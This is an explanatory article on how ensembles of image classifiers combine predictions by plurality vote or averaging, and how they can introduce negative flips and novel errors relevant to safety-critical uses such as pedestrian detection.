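# New errors in ensembles of image classifiers, and what they mean for safety-critical use

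## What an ensemble of classifiers is and how its errors are sorted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same picture and combines their answers into a single label. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its typical member, and researchers have built ensembles for that reason since at least 1990.

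But an ensemble can be more accurate on a test set than every one of its members and still mislabel a picture that one of them got right. Under one common way of combining the members' outputs, it can also return a wrong label that none of them returned. Such errors matter little for sorting holiday photographs, but the maker of a car's pedestrian detector has to account for them, since tests of the individual members may not reveal them.

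### From picture to label

Most image classifiers are now neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled pictures. For each label on the list the network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

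Here $x$ is the picture, $K$ is the number of labels and $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. The class probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. If the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and road sign are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network's label is the one with the highest probability, in this case pedestrian.

Confidence is the probability of that winning label, which is 0.66 in the example. A confidence of 0.66 does not necessarily mean a 66% chance of being right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the usual test, which is that about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A network that meets this standard at every level of confidence is calibrated. The networks they measured were mostly overconfident, meaning their confidence was higher than their accuracy.

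That finding does not hold for the newer designs that Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) studied in *Beyond Overconfidence*, which are underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly labels 86.2% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. Its confidence is too low, giving it a calibration error (roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older network, is less accurate at 81.8% but has a calibration error of only 0.038. A confidence of 0.7 from one network therefore need not mean the same as 0.7 from another, which matters when an ensemble adds the two numbers together.

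### How base networks come to differ

An ensemble combines trained classifiers, called its base networks, which must sometimes disagree for the combination to help. Opitz and Maclin (1999) point out in *Popular Ensemble Methods* that combining identical classifiers gains nothing, and that the members of a good ensemble are accurate and make their mistakes on different inputs.

The simplest way to get networks that disagree is to train them from different random starting weights. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of the same network design that differed only in their starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this into a method. Each network trains on the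 full data, with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the pictures, and the default is five networks. This is what people usually mean by a deep ensemble.

An older method, bagging, varies the data instead. Each network gets a training set of the original size, drawn at random with replacement, so some pictures appear more than once and others not at all. With $N$ pictures, the chance that a given picture is drawn at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which is about 0.63 when $N$ is large. Each network is therefore trained without more than a third of the original pictures.

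Bagging does more harm than good for deep networks. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) compared ensembles of five networks on ImageNet, using either random starts or bagging. For one design, a single network scored 58.9%, the ensemble with random starts 64.1%, and the bagged ensemble 55.0%, although their summary says that every ensemble beat its base model. On a smaller benchmark, they also trained networks on 63% of the data without duplicates and saw similar losses, so the missing images caused the drop. An experiment in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) had a similar result on shrunken ImageNet images. Networks trained on the full data averaged 55%, and their ensemble reached 59%. Networks trained on resampled data averaged 51%, and combining several random starts on the same resampled data raised this to 55%, the same as a single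 network trained on all the data.

Builders can also change the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the training objective or the training dataset. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 networks and ranked the options by how much the errors overlap. Changing only the starting weights leaves the most overlap, followed by changing the training settings, the architecture, the training objective and, with the least overlap, the training dataset.

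### Plurality vote and averaging

Suppose there are $M$ base networks. Write $p_m(k \mid x)$ for the probability that network $m$ gives to label $k$, and $\hat{y}_m(x)$ for the label it returns. A plurality vote counts labels and ignores confidence:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{vote}}(x) = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m(x) = k]$$

The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 when network $m$ returns label $k$ and 0 otherwise, and "arg max" picks the label with the largest total. Averaging takes the mean of the class probabilities first and picks a label only at the end:

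$$\hat{y}_{\text{avg}}(x) = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x)$$

Both rules need some way to break ties, and the sensible one is to pick among the tied labels.

Voting and averaging can produce different results. Suppose one network gives pedestrian 0.70 and cyclist 0.30, while two others give pedestrian 0.45 and cyclist 0.55. The result is cyclist by a vote of two to one, but pedestrian by an average of 0.53 to 0.47, because the first network's margin is larger than the other two margins combined.

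The usual fix for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one constant. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Dividing by a positive constant can't change which logit is largest, so the network keeps all its labels, but the ensemble's average may favour a different label. If rescaling lowers the first network's probability for pedestrian in the example from 0.70 to 0.58, that network still returns pedestrian, but the average now narrowly favours cyclist. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that they had to rescale all their networks to get the best performance from their ensembles.

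The names of these rules vary between papers. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020), a study of classifiers for bird species and other closely similar categories, uses both rules above but calls the first a majority vote. The formula in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) returns a label only if more than half of the networks agree on it. If five networks give one label two votes and three other labels one vote each, a plurality vote returns the label with two votes, but the traffic-sign rule returns nothing, and the car needs a fallback. Averaging methods also differ; Yan and colleagues average the logits and then apply softmax, which can change the winning label.

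### What the combination buys

People usually combine classifiers to improve accuracy. In *Exploring Synergistic Ensemble Learning*, Bashar, Monjur and colleagues (2025) combined three ImageNet networks of different architecture that scored 81.37%, 80.55% and 81.40% on their own. Adding up their class probabilities, which picks the same class as averaging them, gave 83.85%, about 2.4 points more than the best member. That was the largest gain among 455 combinations of three networks, so it is closer to an upper limit for networks of that strength than to a typical result. Three of the strongest networks then available scored 88.84%, 89.56% and 89.24% on their own, and their ensemble reached 90.03%, a gain of only 0.47 points.

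Combining classifiers does not always clearly improve accuracy. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) combined six networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans, and no ensemble was significantly more accurate than the best single network. Each ensemble gave the same answer as that network at least 97.8% of the time.

Simple averaging gave the best-calibrated probabilities in the MRI study, which for some users is reason enough to use it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on pictures from other places, scanners or patient groups. Ensembles remained among the most effective ways to keep confidence reliable under such changes, and worked best when each network was calibrated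 before they were combined. Ensembles need more computation because every picture has to pass through every base network.

### Common, shared and unique errors

How much an ensemble can gain depends on how its base networks' mistakes overlap. A common error is a picture that every base network gets wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. A shared error is a picture that at least two base networks, but not all, get wrong. A unique error is a picture that exactly one base network gets wrong. The table shows invented answers from three networks on six pictures, with wrong labels in italics.

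| Picture | True label | Network A | Network B | Network C | Category | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | no error | pedestrian |
| 2 | cyclist | *pedestrian* | cyclist | cyclist | unique error | cyclist |
| 3 | car | car | *truck* | *truck* | shared error | *truck* |
| 4 | bus | *truck* | *car* | bus | shared error | three-way tie |
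| 5 | pedestrian | *road sign* | *road sign* | *road sign* | common error | *road sign* |
| 6 | cyclist | *pedestrian* | *car* | *road sign* | common error | three-way tie, all wrong |

The categories depend only on how many networks are wrong, not on which wrong answers they give. Pictures 3 and 4 therefore fall in the same category, since two of the three networks are wrong on each. But on picture 3 those two networks give the same wrong answer, which outvotes the right one, while on picture 4 they give different wrong answers, so the ensemble could still choose the right one.

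Anderson and colleagues sorted test pictures in nearly the same way, by how many of five networks got each one right. Lee and colleagues use a related figure called oracle accuracy, which is the share of pictures that at least one base network gets right. Oracle accuracy is four out of six in the table, and it equals 100% minus the rate of common errors. In the MRI study it was 96.75%, because all six networks were wrong on 52 of the scans.

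Common errors in which all the classifiers give the same wrong label, as with picture 5, can be much rarer than common errors as a whole. For example, *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017) tested three classifiers that predict which hidden website a Tor user is visiting. All three were wrong in a third of the error cases, but they all gave the same wrong answer in only 2%.

### Three meanings of "new error"

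None of these categories depends on the ensemble's own answer. Once that answer is considered, people who worry that an ensemble "adds errors" may mean any of three things.

(a) The ensemble is wrong on a picture that every base network gets right.

(b) The ensemble returns a wrong label that no base network returned for that picture. This is a novel error.

(c) The ensemble is wrong on a picture that one particular base network gets right. This is a negative flip.

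The term negative flip comes from Yan and colleagues, who were studying software updates. An update may lower the total number of errors and still break pictures that the old version handled correctly. They measure the damage as a rate over $N$ test pictures with true labels $y_i$:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}^{\text{new}}_i \neq y_i \text{ and } \hat{y}^{\text{old}}_i = y_i]$$

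For an ensemble, the base network counts as the old version and the ensemble as the new one. The negative flip rate depends on which base network serves as the reference. Under a plurality vote, picture 3 is a negative flip for network A, but not for B or C, which had already misclassified it.

Accuracy figures don't show negative flips, because an ensemble's gain over a given network is the share of pictures it corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong. A gain of 2.4 points could mean that the ensemble corrected 2.4% of the pictures and got none newly wrong, or that it corrected 6.4% and got 4% newly wrong.

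| Kind of new error | Plurality vote | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrong where every base network is right | impossible | impossible |
| (b) Novel error | impossible | possible with three or more labels |
| (c) Negative flip | possible | possible |

Under both rules, when all base networks give the same label, the ensemble gives it too, which explains the top row. Voting can't produce a novel error because a label needs at least one vote to win, but averaging can, since a label that every network ranks second may have the highest average.

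A novel error doesn't always make things worse. Every network is already wrong on picture 6, so if averaging returned "bus", it would replace three wrong answers with a fourth. If some network had been right, the same novel error would also be a negative flip. A label that no network chose may also be correct. Anderson and colleagues write that when none of the individual models is right, combining them "will also fail". This is true of their voting rule, but their averaging rule could return the correct label, "cyclist", for picture 6. Oracle accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy of voting but not of averaging.

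The "impossible" entries are impossible only under these two rules. Stacked ensembles, such as the one in the MRI study, use another model that learns from examples how to turn the base networks' outputs into a final label. That model can overrule base networks that all agree and are all correct, unless its designer requires it to follow unanimous outputs.

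## Voting: which errors it removes and which it adds

A plurality vote corrects a mistake whenever the right label gets more votes than any other label. With three or more networks, this always happens for a unique error, because only one network names a wrong label and at least two name the right one. With two networks, the same mistake produces a tie.

When most networks are wrong, the result of the vote depends on how their votes are split among the wrong labels. Suppose two of five networks recognise a cyclist. If the other three each choose a different wrong label, "cyclist" wins with two votes against one for each rival. If two of the three agree, the vote is tied at two each, and if all three agree, the wrong label wins. Wrong votes tend to concentrate on a few labels. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) point out in *How many classifiers do we need?* that a reasonable model may mistake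 a dog for another animal but is unlikely to mistake it for a car or an aeroplane.

Averaging can sometimes correct a common error, but voting can't, because the right label has no votes.

### Unanimity, ties and abstention

If all the networks predict the same label, it gets every vote and wins. This property is called unanimity. Voting also cannot produce novel errors, because a label that no network predicts gets no votes.

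Both arguments assume that the tie-break picks among the tied labels. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) allows ties to be broken in any way, which is fine for proving upper limits on error, but a working system needs a definite rule. Choosing at random can give different answers for the same image. Letting one designated network decide avoids that, but with only two networks it makes the second one useless, because the answer is always the designated network's label. A builder could also pick the tied label with the highest average probability. Answering "obstacle" whenever there is a tie is riskier than it looks, because it can return a label that no network gave.

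The other option is to return nothing. The table compares a plurality vote among five networks with the previous section's traffic-sign rule, which requires more than half of the votes.

| Right votes | Wrong votes | Plurality vote | More than half required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | any 2 | right | right |
| 2 | 3 different labels | right | no answer |
| 2 | 2 for one label, 1 for another | tie | no answer |
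| 2 | 3 for one label | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 2 for one label, 2 others | wrong | no answer |
| 0 | 5 for one label | wrong | wrong |

The stricter rule returns fewer wrong labels but also fewer right ones. It still returns any label that all the members agree on, and it can't return a novel error unless the fallback supplies a label of its own. A comparison of the two rules has to report abstentions separately, because counting them as errors makes the stricter rule look worse than the plurality vote, and leaving them out hides how often the car has to act without a label from the ensemble.

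### Condorcet's calculation

The usual argument for voting is more than two centuries old. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, asked how the reliability of a jury depends on its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose there are two possible answers, each voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right grows with the number of voters, as long as that number is odd, and approaches 1. For $M$ voters it is

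$$P_M = \sum_{j=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{j} p^j (1-p)^{M-j}$$

where $j$ counts the voters who are right. Three networks that are each right 80% of the time give $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$.

| Each network right | 3 networks | 5 networks | 9 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

To see why the probability grows, add two voters to a group of $M = 2r+1$. The result changes only if the old vote was decided by a single vote and both newcomers voted against the winner. Subtracting the chance of a change for the worse from the chance of a change for the better gives

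$$P_{M+2} - P_M = \binom{2r+1}{r}\,[p(1-p)]^{r+1}\,(2p-1)$$

The last factor is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below. When $p$ is below one half, every added pair of voters makes the majority less reliable.

Condorcet also noticed that the steady improvement breaks down if the group can have an even number of members (recounted in Mattei and Garreau, 2023, *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*). Two voters who break ties with a coin toss are right with probability $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, the same as one voter.

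Image classifiers usually choose among more than two labels, which weakens the requirement on each voter. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that under a plurality vote each independent voter only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples, each voter chooses among five options, picking the right one with probability 0.35 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. The right option finishes alone in first place 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. Ensembles of networks are rarely that large, so the modest gains from the first few voters matter more to them than the accuracy that very large groups approach.

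### When the voters are not independent

The errors of separately trained networks may not be independent, even though the networks don't influence each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication, because voters who never communicate can still share the causes of their judgments, such as the same misleading evidence. Networks share training pictures, and any fog in the photograph they have to label is in the input to all of them.

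Voting can add errors on hard pictures, as an invented test with two labels shows. On the 90% of pictures that are clear, each network is right with probability 0.95. The other 10% show pedestrians half hidden by fog, and on those each network is right with probability 0.3. Errors are independent within each group. One network is then right on 88.5% of all pictures. A vote of three or five networks is right on 91.5%, but a vote of seven is right on 91.2%, and accuracy falls towards 90% as more networks join. This happens because the vote is soon right on almost every clear picture, while each added pair of networks makes a wrong vote more likely on the foggy ones. Someone who knew only the 88.5% figure and assumed that errors were independent across all pictures would predict 96.3% for three networks.

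One version of Condorcet's theorem covers voters who face both easy and misleading cases. It requires that cases where a voter has a 0.7 chance of being right be at least as common as cases where the chance is 0.3, and likewise for every other pair of probabilities equally far above and below one half. Accuracy then rises with the number of voters, but its limit is the share of easy cases plus half the share of cases on which voters are right half the time. The foggy test doesn't meet the requirement because it has pictures at 0.3 but none at 0.7, so accuracy on it can peak and then fall as voters are added.

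Mattei and Garreau saw an ensemble both remove and add errors when separating melanomas from harmless skin growths. They built it by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaging the outputs. As they added runs, overall accuracy showed no clear trend, but accuracy rose on the pictures that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the rest.

### Three classifiers, ten objects

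By Condorcet's calculation, a majority vote of three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2000) considered three classifiers that each label exactly six of the same ten objects correctly, and listed all the ways their right and wrong answers could overlap. There are 28, ignoring which classifier is which. Depending on the overlap, the majority vote is right on four to nine of the ten objects.

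Each of the three classifiers makes four errors, so the total is always twelve. A unique error adds one to that total, a shared error two and a common error three. In the table, a vote counts as right if at least two classifiers are right.

| Arrangement | No errors | Unique errors | Shared errors | Common errors | Vote right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixed | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
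| Identical classifiers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Worst | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

If three classifiers make twelve errors in total on ten objects, the result of the vote depends on how the errors are arranged. In the best arrangement, nine errors fall on separate objects, where the other two classifiers outvote them, and the remaining three fall on the tenth object, which the vote gets wrong. In the worst arrangement, the errors fall in pairs on six objects, and the vote fails on all six because two wrong votes are just enough to win. Yet every object has at least one classifier that gets it right, so there are no common errors and oracle accuracy is ten out of ten.

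In 12 of the 28 arrangements, the vote is more accurate than it would be with independent classifiers. In 11 it matches the individual classifiers, which each get six objects right, and in 5 it is less accurate than they are. These counts are not probabilities, since nobody knows how often each arrangement occurs in practice. With 100 objects there are 36,151 arrangements, and in 31.2% of them the vote is less accurate than the classifiers it combines.

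A natural way to look for trouble is to compare the classifiers two at a time. Kuncheva and colleagues used a statistic called $Q$:

$$Q = \frac{N^{11}N^{00} - N^{10}N^{01}}{N^{11}N^{00} + N^{10}N^{01}}$$

Here $N^{11}$ is the number of objects that both classifiers get right, $N^{00}$ is the number that both get wrong, and the other two terms are the numbers that only one gets right. $Q$ is zero for independent classifiers, positive if they tend to succeed on the same objects, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. It is −0.5 for every pair in the best arrangement and 0.33 for every pair in the worst, which fits the intuition that classifiers should fail on different objects.

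But $Q$ is also 0.33 for every pair in the mixed arrangement, where the vote is right on eight objects. The pairwise counts are the same in the mixed and worst arrangements: any two classifiers are both right on four objects and both wrong on two, and only one is right on the remaining four. So no statistic computed only from pairs can distinguish a vote that gets eight right from one that gets four right. To tell them apart, a tester has to count how many networks are wrong on each picture.

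Strongly negative values of $Q$ do guarantee a good result in these small experiments. In a follow-up, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) found that the greatest improvement requires all pairs to have the same negative dependence. Builders can't count on negative dependence, however. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, describe negatively correlated classifiers as very unlikely in real problems, and trained networks generally err together more often than independent ones would.

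### At most twice the average error rate

Four out of ten is the lowest possible score for three classifiers that are each right on six, and the reason gives a general limit. Let $W(x)$ be the fraction of the networks that are wrong on picture $x$. If $W(x)$ is below one half, the right label has more than half of the votes and wins. A wrong vote therefore requires $W(x) \geq 1/2$, or equivalently $2W(x) \geq 1$, which gives

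$$\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{vote}}(x) \neq y] \leq 2W(x)$$

The left side is 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of $W(x)$ over all pictures is the average error rate of the base networks, $\bar{e}$. Averaging both sides gives $e_{\text{vote}} \leq 2\bar{e}$, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average base error rate. Kim and colleagues trace this bound to work from 1998.

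With an odd number of networks, exactly half can't be wrong. A wrong vote needs at least $(M+1)/2$ wrong networks, and the same argument gives the slightly better bound

$$e_{\text{vote}} \leq \frac{2M}{M+1}\,\bar{e}$$

The error rate of a majority vote can be at most 1.5 times the networks' average error rate for three networks, 1.67 times for five and 1.8 times for nine. Kuncheva's three classifiers have an average error rate of 0.4, so their vote can be wrong on at most $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ of the objects, and the worst arrangement of their errors reaches that limit. The limit also holds for any subset of the pictures, because it is derived picture by picture. If five networks mislabel 3% of night-time pictures on average, their vote mislabels at most 5% of them.

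The bound compares the vote with the average network, not with the best one. Suppose one network is wrong on 1% of pictures and two others are wrong on 10%, always making the same mistakes as each other. The vote is then wrong on at least 10%, ten times the rate of the best network. Improving the best network further could make this ratio arbitrarily large, as long as the other two keep outvoting it.

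Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, constructed cases in which the vote's error rate comes arbitrarily close to the bound of twice the classifiers' average. In one case with two labels, slightly fewer than half of the classifiers are always right and the rest are always wrong, so the average error rate is just over 50% and the vote is wrong every time. They regard such ensembles as pathological and the bound as almost always uninformative in practice. The bound can be far too high. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) explains that if slightly fewer than half of the voters are wrong on each example, the vote is always right, although the bound allows an error rate of almost 100%.

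Theisen and colleagues also gave a condition that rules out the bad cases, which they call competence. For every $t$ between 0 and one half, it requires

$$P\big(t \leq W < \tfrac{1}{2}\big) \geq P\big(\tfrac{1}{2} \leq W \leq 1-t\big)$$

An ensemble is competent if, roughly, narrow wins for the right label are at least as common as equally narrow defeats, and the same holds for wider margins that still leave some votes on the losing side. A competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its average network. Kuncheva's worst arrangement fails the condition at $t = 1/3$, because it has six objects on which two thirds of the classifiers are wrong and none on which one third are. The condition held for ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, and on altered versions of those photographs. It failed slightly on two language tasks. Even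 where the condition holds, individual networks can have negative flips, and the best network may still be more accurate than the vote.

Newer bounds also use the rate at which the networks disagree. Kim and colleagues derived one that was tighter than earlier ones on CIFAR-10 networks, but judged it still too loose to estimate the vote's error rate.

### When one random voter beats the full vote

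There is an exact way to tell whether a vote will beat its average member. On pictures the vote gets right, count the wrong votes that it overruled. On pictures it gets wrong, count the right votes that it overruled. With $N$ pictures,

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{vote}} - \text{average accuracy} = \frac{\text{wrong votes overruled} - \text{right votes overruled}}{M N}$$

Each overruled right vote is a negative flip for the network that cast it. In Kuncheva's best arrangement, the majority overrules nine wrong votes and no right ones, a gain of $9/30$, or three objects in ten. In the worst, it overrules six right votes and no wrong ones, a loss of $6/30$, or two objects in ten.

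A system that picks one network at random for each picture and returns its label would also achieve the average accuracy. When the right-hand side is negative, this system is more accurate than the full vote. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) gives the example of three classifiers, each with an error rate of 10%. If each pair errs together on 5% of the pictures while the third classifier is right, the vote is wrong on 15% of the pictures, and a randomly chosen classifier is wrong on 10%.

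Bax also considered the cases in between, where the system draws an odd number $v$ of the $M$ networks at random for each picture and takes their majority vote. Suppose $i$ networks are wrong about a picture, and treat the vote as wrong whenever most of the voters drawn are wrong. The chance of a wrong vote is then

$$r(M,i,v) = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{v}} \sum_{v/2 < j \leq v} \binom{M-i}{v-j}\binom{i}{j}$$

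where $j$ counts the wrong networks among those drawn.

When networks are drawn at random from an ensemble to vote on a picture, drawing more of them makes a wrong result less likely if fewer than half of the ensemble's networks are wrong about that picture, and more likely if more than half are. The chance stops changing once the minority has too few networks to win the vote. For example, if 51 of 101 networks are wrong, a single network drawn at random is wrong about half the time, while a vote of all 101 is always wrong.

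A test set contains both kinds of picture, so the best number of voters depends on the mixture. Bax showed that any odd number can be the best. The following invented example uses five networks.

| Networks wrong | Share of pictures | One random voter | Three random voters | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% wrong | 0% wrong | 0% wrong |
| 3 of 5 | 20% | 60% wrong | 70% wrong | 100% wrong |
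| All pictures | 100% | 28% wrong | 14% wrong | 20% wrong |

Three networks are enough to outvote every unique error. On the other pictures, the full vote is always wrong because three wrong networks outvote two correct ones. In 30% of the possible draws of three networks, both correct networks are included and outvote the wrong one.

Bax recommends choosing the number of voters for a real ensemble by counting how many networks misclassify each picture in a validation set (labelled pictures not used to train or choose the networks) and putting those counts into the formula. This gives estimates at least as steady as those from drawing voters at random, and one pass through the pictures is enough to get estimates for every possible number of voters.

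If an ensemble draws its voting networks at random, however, it can label the same picture differently the second time. An engineer who replays a recorded failure of a pedestrian detector may therefore be unable to reproduce it unless the car logged which networks it drew.

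## Averaging: how a label that no network chose can win

*The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes averaging as the most common way to combine neural networks. Averaging uses the probabilities of all the labels, while a plurality vote uses only each network's top label. When the networks disagree about the top label but share a second choice, that second choice may have the highest average and win, even though no network ranked it first.

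### Three networks and one stretch of road

Suppose three base networks process the same picture from a car's camera and choose among three labels.

| | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Clear road | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | cyclist |
| Network 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | pedestrian |
| Network 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | cyclist |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | clear road |

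The vote is two to one for "cyclist", but the average for that label is only $(0.50 + 0.05 + 0.50)/3 = 0.35$, because network 2 gives it 0.05. "Clear road" comes second in all three networks with 0.45 each time, so it has the highest average and wins.

If there is a cyclist on the road, the averaged ensemble has made a novel error, which is also a negative flip for networks 1 and 3. The vote would have been right. Each network would pass a test that accepts any kind of road user as the answer for this picture, but the ensemble would fail it. If there is a pedestrian, the ensemble has also made a novel error, with a negative flip for network 2. The vote would have been wrong too, but it would still have reported a road user. If the road is clear, all three networks were wrong and averaging has corrected a common error.

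### Correcting common errors means risking novel ones

An ensemble can correct a common error only by returning a label that no network chose. But the combining rule receives only the networks' outputs, so it must return the same label whenever those outputs are the same. If a clear road and a half-hidden cyclist can produce the same outputs, a rule that corrects the common error on the clear road will make a novel error on the cyclist. A rule that always returns one of the chosen labels makes no novel errors, but it can't correct common ones.

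Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the unchosen label is right. Suppose 100 pictures all produce the outputs in the table, and that 45 show a clear road, 35 a cyclist and 20 a pedestrian, in line with the averaged probabilities. Averaging labels every picture a clear road and is right on 45, while voting labels every picture a cyclist and is right on 35. But all 55 of averaging's errors miss somebody on the road. Of voting's 65 errors, 45 put a cyclist on an empty road and 20 mislabel a pedestrian as a cyclist. A car maker may well prefer voting, even though it is less accurate.

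The benefit can also be small in practice. Anderson and colleagues found 192 common errors among 5,661 test pictures of birds when they compared five classifiers of different design. When at most one of the classifiers had labelled a picture correctly, their ensembles almost always got it wrong. When they combined five networks of the same design, averaging was still more accurate than voting in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the other, but the gain was never more than 0.43 percentage points.

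### Why unanimous networks are never overruled

Averaging can return a label that no network chose, but it can't overrule networks that all chose the same one. Suppose every network gives label $k$ a higher probability than label $j$:

$$p_m(k \mid x) > p_m(j \mid x) \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

Adding up the $M$ inequalities and dividing by $M$ gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x) > \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(j \mid x)$$

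If all the networks choose $k$, each gives $k$ a higher probability than any other label $j$, so $k$ has the highest average, which proves unanimity. The same argument works for a weighted average, as long as each network has a single positive weight that applies to all its probabilities.

The proof also shows that label $j$ can't win if every network ranks the same other label above it. In the example, "clear road" could win because network 2 ranks it above cyclist, and networks 1 and 3 rank it above pedestrian.

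The result also has a geometric explanation. With three labels, every possible output is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for complete certainty in one label. The triangle divides into three kite-shaped regions, one for each winning label, which meet at the centre, where all three probabilities are one third. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The average of points in a region therefore also lies in that region, so if all the networks agree on a label, their average also gives that label the highest probability.

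The cyclist and pedestrian regions together contain all the outputs that indicate a road user. This combined region is not convex, because the clear-road region cuts into it as far as the centre of the triangle. A straight line from network 1's output to network 2's starts in the cyclist region and ends in the pedestrian region, but the middle seven ninths of it lie in the clear-road region. The average of the three networks' outputs is a third of the way along this line, so it falls in the clear-road region.

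### How much confidence rules out a novel error

Novel errors need networks with fairly low confidence. Suppose the networks choose $m$ different labels between them, and the lowest confidence of any network is $c$. A label that no network chose can get at most $1-c$ from each network, so its average is at most $1-c$. At least one of the chosen labels has $M/m$ or more of the networks behind it, each giving it at least $c$, so its average is at least $c/m$. The unchosen label can't win if

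$$\frac{c}{m} > 1 - c, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad c > \frac{m}{m+1}$$

If the networks choose two different labels and every confidence is above 2/3, no novel error can occur. The threshold rises to 3/4 for three chosen labels and 5/6 for five. These thresholds can't be lowered without more information. For example, if two networks output (0.65, 0, 0.35) and (0, 0.65, 0.35), their average is (0.325, 0.325, 0.35), and the third label wins.

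Counting the votes gives a less demanding condition. If the most popular label has $v$ of the $M$ votes, its average is at least $vc/M$, and no novel error can occur when $c > M/(M+v)$. For a two-to-one vote the threshold is 0.6, but the networks in the road example had a confidence of only 0.5. A car can check either condition while driving, since neither requires the true label. Meeting either one guarantees only that some network chose the winning label, which may still be wrong.

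The thresholds apply to the probabilities as they enter the average, so rescaling the networks' logits can create or remove novel errors. Dividing all the logits in the road example by a temperature of 0.25 raises each network's confidence from 0.50 to about 0.604. The average becomes about (0.403, 0.201, 0.396), and cyclist wins. As the temperature falls towards zero, every confidence approaches 1 and averaging turns into a plurality vote, which eliminates both novel errors and corrections of common errors. The ensemble also loses the smoother probability estimates that *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes as potentially useful in critical applications.

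If there are only two labels, novel errors cannot occur, however confident the networks are. When the networks disagree, at least one network has chosen each label, and when they all agree, the average picks the label they chose.

### One confident network against several unsure ones

Two-label ensembles can still have negative flips, and averaging produces some that voting would not. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing, and the labels are pedestrian and clear road. Two networks output (0.55, 0.45) and are right, while the third outputs (0.05, 0.95). The average is about (0.38, 0.62), so the ensemble reports a clear road. Only the third network is wrong, so this is a unique error, which a vote of three networks always corrects.

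With two labels, the result depends on the sum of the networks' margins, where a margin is the difference between a network's two probabilities. The two correct networks have margins of 0.10 each, so the third can outweigh them by giving the wrong label a probability above 0.60. It could outweigh nine such networks by outputting (0.01, 0.99). Averaging helps in the same way when the confident network is right and the less confident ones are wrong.

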